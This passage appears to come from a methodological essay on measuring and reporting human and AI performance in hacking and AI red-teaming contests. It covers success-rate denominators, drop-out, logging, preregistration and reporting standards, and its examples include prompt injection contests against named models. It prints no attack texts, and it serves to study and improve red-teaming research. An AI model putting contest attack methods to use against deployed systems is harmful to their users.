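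Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans. That figure includes more than 4,000 teams that solved nothing, many of which may never have opened a challenge. But counting only teams with at least one success leaves out people who tried hard and failed, so the 22% is biased in the other direction. A better reference group would be all teams that downloaded at least one challenge. Hack The Box could probably identify these teams, since it already measures solving times from when a participant first opens a challenge.

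The "best AI" in Cyber Apocalypse was also the best of four agents. The other three came 2,496th, 2,953rd and 3,199th, so even the second-best agent ranked below the middle of the teams that solved at least one challenge. Palisade ran these three agents and explains that its software was not designed to connect to external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Ignoring badly prepared agents is reasonable when the aim, as here, is to find out what AI can do at its best. But the matching human figure is then the best team's result, not the average of everyone who registered.

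The organisers also chose the challenges for the first contest with AI in mind. They picked cryptography and reverse engineering because agents could work on these without connecting to other machines, and they aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Teams with equal scores were ranked by time, so with scores this close to the maximum, speed decided most of the ranking.

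But teams used very different amounts of time. *CAI* (2025), written by the developers of the winning AI agent, reports that the agent was active for only three of the event's 48 hours. The final ranking therefore doesn't show how it would have done with the other 45, though it had already solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Human teams may also have started late, slept or stopped early. Organisers could compare teams more fairly by reporting how many challenges each had solved after the same number of active hours.

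Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon, and found that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour. As with METR's tasks, using only successful times makes hard challenges look shorter than they are. But the clock also ran while people slept or worked on something else during the five-day contest, which makes challenges look longer. The estimate changes with how highly ranked a team must be to count as expert, though it stays within the same order of magnitude.

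It is becoming harder to define a human team, because its members may be using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people who used an AI assistant at an in-person hacking contest and compared them with autonomous agents on the same challenges. The people were often the limiting factor, because they wrote poor prompts and left out information that the AI needed. In an online contest, organisers can't easily tell which teams are using such help. If many are, the human score measures how well participants use AI, and an autonomous agent that beats it may be beating another AI whose performance was limited by its user.

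## What to record and report

Organisers who want to know which teams used AI have to ask before the teams leave. Most corrections for stopping, retries and volunteering also depend on records that nobody can reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that problems with success rates often can't be fixed afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments because existing logs were not enough. Survey researchers have the same problem. *Medical Students’ Acceptance of Digital Entrustable Professional Activities* followed a reporting checklist for web surveys but could not say what share of visitors took part because it had no log of unique visitors.

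### Before the contest

The organiser first writes down what she wants to estimate. Suppose she plans to invite all 5,000 users of one platform to attack model A on ten goals over two weeks. Her estimand could be the share of those users who would succeed at least once within ten attempts, if all of them took part and chose their own goals. This fixes the population, the attempt budget and the rule for combining attempts. Her plan also needs:

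- the closing date, and what would justify closing early or extending
- any limit on attempts, and what happens after a success
- how she will recruit and pay people
- what counts as an attempt, a duplicate and an active participant
- the main analysis, including how it treats people who quit

She then *preregisters* the plan by depositing a dated copy that she can't alter. Otherwise she could choose definitions after seeing the results, for example by counting people as active only if they solved something.

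Researchers can still change a study after preregistering it. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, researchers should say where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, and report important changes made after the start, with reasons. A contest organiser who adds a model halfway through can likewise report the addition and the reason for it.

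The plan should also include the instructions to participants. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow them, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often under instructions that gave examples of harm, and less often under those that defined the harm. The experiment varied the risk named in the instructions, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways, so these two results are weaker than the number of attacks suggests. People may also react differently from an AI attacker. Still, publishing the instructions takes almost no effort, and without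 them a reader can't tell whether two contests set the same task.

### During the contest

The log should have one row for every attempt, including those that nobody submits. Each row needs:

- a code for the participant that stays the same across sessions
- the exact model version, its settings and the goal
- the start and end times
- the text of the attempt and the model's response
- whether the participant submitted it, and what the judge decided

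The organiser should mark duplicates but keep them, since she can't restore them once they're deleted. She should also log who saw the invitation and who registered.

The platform can ask for a *reason for stopping* when someone leaves, or by email after a day of inactivity. A short menu is enough, with options for success, no more ideas, no time, a better target elsewhere and a technical fault. People won't always answer, or answer truthfully, but their answers still help to separate those who ran out of ideas from those who ran out of time. The organiser can record bans and outages herself. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, successes against one model, SecAlign 70B, levelled off for a while, which Dziemian and colleagues attribute to temporary problems with access to the model. Without a record of the outage, the flat stretch could suggest that attackers had run out of ideas.

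The log can't include practice on private accounts or tips from friends. At the end, the organiser can ask participants about both and about their use of AI assistants.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format for AI test results that could hold much of this information. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, the settings they used and how they computed the score, and it can include the individual outputs. A contest log also needs the order of each person's attempts and the reason they stopped.

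### After the contest

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| People invited, registered and active, with the definition of "active" | A success rate among active people can leave out most of those who tried and failed. |
| Attempts per person: mean, median and the share made by the most active | A few people may account for most of the data. |
| Successes, with counts of attempts, submissions, sessions, people and goals | The same successes give very different percentages with different denominators. |
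| Success within several attempt budgets, such as 1, 10 and 50 | The rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate for 50. |
| A survival curve, with the number still trying at each point | The end of the curve may depend on two or three people. |
| Drop-out, the reasons for it and worst-case bounds | People who quit may have had better or worse chances than those who stayed. |
| Intervals that resample participants | Attempts by the same person are not independent. |
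| Attempts and successes for every model and goal | Uneven effort can reverse a ranking. |
| The judge's error rates for each model | A judge can be stricter with one model than with another. |
| The share of successful attacks that work again | Some attacks worked only by luck. |
| Sponsors, prizes and instructions, with the date of every change | Changes affect who enters, what they try and when they stop. |

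A comparison with AI needs the same figures for the AI side, including how many agents or settings the evaluators tried before choosing the best. Time limits are easy to forget. In an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images, *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 had a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

Some AI researchers reported effort per success well before the current contests. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to fool a language model that had to decide whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither. A worker kept writing statements for a passage until the model made a mistake or the worker reached the limit of five tries in the first round or ten in later rounds. The paper reports these limits, the mean and median number of tries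 (5.7 and 3), the time taken, and how often the model was wrong before and after other people checked the examples (18.5% and 9.5%).

These details let readers test the conclusions. For example, the mean number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the second, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that the task had become harder. The higher limit on tries would also have raised the mean, but only by about half a try if the first round's unchecked error rate of 29.7% applied to every try. Most of the increase therefore probably reflects a harder task.

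A table heading describes the 5.7 as tries per verified example, but the text describes it as tries per passage, including passages on which the worker reached the limit. The text is probably right, because at a verified error rate of 9.5%, one verified example would take about 10.5 tries.

### A specimen report and a faulty one

A short report on the contest against model A might read as follows.

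> From 1 to 14 June, the organiser invited all 5,000 users of one platform to attack model A on ten goals. Of these, 400 registered and 250 made at least one attempt. They made 20,000 attempts (median 18 each), and ten people made 52% of them. Participants made 3,000 submissions and had 600 successes, which is 20% of submissions and 3.0% of attempts (95% interval, resampling participants: 2.1–4.2%). Each goal received between 700 and 5,200 attempts, and weighting the goals equally gives a success rate of 3.3% per attempt. An estimated 20% of participants would succeed within 10 attempts (bounds 18–40%; 150 still trying) and 43% within 50 (bounds 30–88%; 30 still trying). Of the 250 participants, 170 never succeeded, and most of them blamed lack of time. The organiser reran 100 randomly chosen successes, and 44% of the 500 reruns worked. Prizes totalled $20,000, and the organiser doubled the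 prize per success on day 8. She preregistered the analysis. The results describe volunteers, and the intervals don't account for self-selection.

By attempt 10, 45 of the 250 participants had succeeded and 55 had given up. Any of those 55 might have succeeded by then if they had kept trying, so the bounds on the number who could have succeeded are 45 and 100. By attempt 50, 75 had succeeded and 145 had given up, so the bounds are 75 and 220, which are too wide to be very informative. The full report would also include the complete curve, the counts for each goal and the judge's error rates.

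Here is a faulty report on the same contest, with a letter after each error.

> Elite hackers (a) launched 20,000 attacks on model A, which resisted 80% of them (b), with a margin of error of 1.4 points (c). A typical attacker needed nine attempts to break it (d). Goal 7 was the safest, with only four successes against 26 for goal 2 (e). Successes rose in the second week as attackers learned the model's weaknesses (f). The contest produced 600 attacks that reliably break the model (g).

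| Error | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| a | The participants were volunteers from one platform, and nobody had measured their skill. |
| b | The 80% is the share of submissions that failed. The share of attempts that failed was 97%. |
| c | The margin treats 3,000 submissions as independent, although they came from at most 250 people. |
| d | Nine is the median among the 80 people who succeeded. An estimated 57% of participants would still have had no success after 50 attempts. |
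| e | People made 700 attempts at goal 7 and 5,200 at goal 2, so the success rates were 0.6% and 0.5%. |
| f | The organiser doubled the prize per success on day 8, which could also explain the rise. |
| g | Only 44% of the reruns worked. |

Some of the errors make the model look less robust than it was. Error (b) makes it look almost seven times as vulnerable per attempt as it was, and error (d) makes it look much easier to break.

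### What existing standards leave out

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (January 2024) found no unified protocols for reporting the results of red teaming, and proposed a bank of questions as a starting point. Organisers can borrow much of what they need from survey research and medicine, although neither field developed its methods for contests.

Survey research has useful rules for reporting how volunteers were recruited. *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys* (Eysenbach, 2004) introduced CHERRIES, a checklist for online surveys, many of which are open to anyone who visits a website. It asks for the wording of the announcement, the incentives and three rates: the share of site visitors who saw the survey, the share of those who agreed to take part, and the share of those who finished. The original checklist swapped the numerator and denominator in all three rates, and *Correction* (Eysenbach,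 2012) fixed the error.

CHERRIES is less useful on stopping. It includes items on completion rate and on how researchers handled unfinished questionnaires, but these depend on the questionnaire having a last page, and a contest usually has no equivalent. It also treats repeated entries by one person as a problem to prevent or remove, whereas in a contest the retries are a large part of the data.

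The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, is stricter about precision. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to say whether participants were volunteers and whether they received any incentives. If the sample is not random, researchers may publish a measure of precision only if they describe in detail the model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. Otherwise they must say that they are not giving one, and explain how the sampling method may affect the conclusions. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) repeats this rule in a shorter list. A contest organiser who followed the rule could not publish a 95% interval for a success rate without describing the model behind it, which seems right. The rules also cover people who leave a standing panel of respondents, but not how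 often someone retries a task.

Medical researchers have thought hardest about drop-out. In their reporting guideline, Hopewell and colleagues ask for a diagram that follows participants through the trial, a definition of who is in each analysis, and an explanation of how the researchers handled missing data. An organiser could easily use a similar diagram to follow participants from invitation to last attempt. But the guideline is for randomised trials, so it has no item for participants who choose their own targets and number of attempts.

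Among AI standards, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of what models know about chemical and biological weapons. Developers should report uncertainty, the number of runs, and whether they preregistered the results that would change their conclusions. If they use a human baseline, they should describe who took part, how they recruited participants and elicited their performance, and how the human test differed from the AI one. The baseline criteria draw on recommendations by Wei and others (2025), including advice to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. That calculation is of limited help if many participants then quit. The STREAM checklist has no separate item for drop-out or attempts per person, and McCaslin and colleagues say this first version is not sufficient for red teaming.

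Other AI standards start from benchmark results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combine information about benchmarks, models and test runs in one record. They found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. They leave commitments made before a test to preregistration systems, which is sensible for a tool that gathers published results automatically, but it means the stopping rule is left to those systems too.

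A new checklist would probably help, though not everyone would follow it. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of over 16,000 medical trials, in which trials in journals that endorsed the CONSORT guideline reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in other journals. They note that the guideline may not be the cause, since careful journals may be more likely to endorse it. Compliance with CHERRIES is uneven. *Quality of reporting web-based and non-web-based survey studies* found that 74 of 100 papers on web surveys described the target population, the sampling frame and the use of a convenience sample, but only four described the consent process in detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025, before the STREAM standard came out, and found that some of the details STREAM recommends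 were in none of them.

### Objections to disclosure

A log of attempts can identify people even without names, especially if the contest also has a public scoreboard. Anyone who knew the most active user of the Crucible platform could probably recognise that person's record from its almost 38,000 attempts. AAPOR now tells researchers to consider how readily available AI tools could identify participants from published data. The organiser can publish tables that group people by number of attempts, in bands such as 1–9 and 10–49, and merge bands that contain few people.

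Readers can't resample participants from such a table, so the organiser has to publish those intervals herself. She can also square each person's number of attempts and publish the sum, which lets readers estimate how much clustering widens an interval. If one person made most of the attempts, though, readers can work out roughly how many even from that sum.

**Dangerous data.** Attack texts could help criminals, but most of the reporting table consists of counts. Dziemian and colleagues gave different groups different levels of access to the texts. They published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on no closed-source model. Each partner lab got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI got the full data. The 95 public attacks can't be used to estimate success rates, because the organisers chose them for being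 relatively harmless. The two government bodies could check the rates, but they aren't fully independent, because their staff are among the paper's authors.

STREAM allows a developer to withhold hazardous details if it shows them to an independent party, which then publishes a statement about them. Similarly, an auditor could compare a contest's log with the published counts and re-judge a random sample of the successes.

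Most of this reporting takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers to their own criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. Most figures for a contest come from the log, so a short program can produce them. Reruns and checks on the judge take more work, but the organiser can do them on a sample. In the specimen contest, 500 reruns added 2.5% to the number of model runs.

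Some people may not volunteer if they know that the organiser records every failure, or if they want to keep a method secret from rivals. She can promise not to release attack texts until the contest ends and to keep failures off the public scoreboard. The question about stopping may also annoy people, and Eysenbach notes that the number of questions in a survey affects how many people finish it. If the organiser asks a random half of the participants this question, she can see whether that half makes fewer attempts or is less likely to return.

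### A small randomised arm

Full disclosure shows readers how much the volunteers chose for themselves, but to learn what would have happened otherwise, the organiser has to take some of those choices away.

The easiest way to reduce bias from participants choosing their own goals is to assign each person's first five attempts to one random goal before letting them choose freely. In the specimen contest, this would give about 25 people and 125 attempts per goal. At a 3% success rate, each goal would have about four successes, too few to rank the goals. But pooling the assigned attempts would give an overall success rate that weights the goals roughly equally, measured before people have had much time to learn or leave. That rate would still describe only volunteers, and some may quit before finishing the five attempts.

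To learn about people who would not have volunteered, the organiser needs a random sample. Suppose she draws 80 of the 5,000 users before announcing the contest and offers each $100 to make up to ten attempts under the contest's rules, stopping early only after a success. If 72 accept and nine succeed, the success rate is 12.5%, compared with an estimated 20% within ten attempts among the volunteers. Depending on how the eight who refused would have done, the rate for all 80 could be anywhere from 11% to 21%. Even without considering refusals, the 95% interval from sampling error for the 72 is roughly 7% to 22%, so the volunteers may be no better than the average user.

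With 300 people instead of 72, the interval would narrow to about 9% to 17%, but the payments would rise from $7,200 to $30,000, more than the contest's prizes. Paid people may also try less hard than enthusiasts, which would lower their success rate even if they were equally skilled. Letting them win the contest's prizes on top of the fee would reduce the difference in effort. An organiser who can afford only the smaller panel can still check for a large gap. If the volunteers had succeeded 40% of the time instead of 20%, 72 people would have been enough to show that the volunteers were not typical of the platform.
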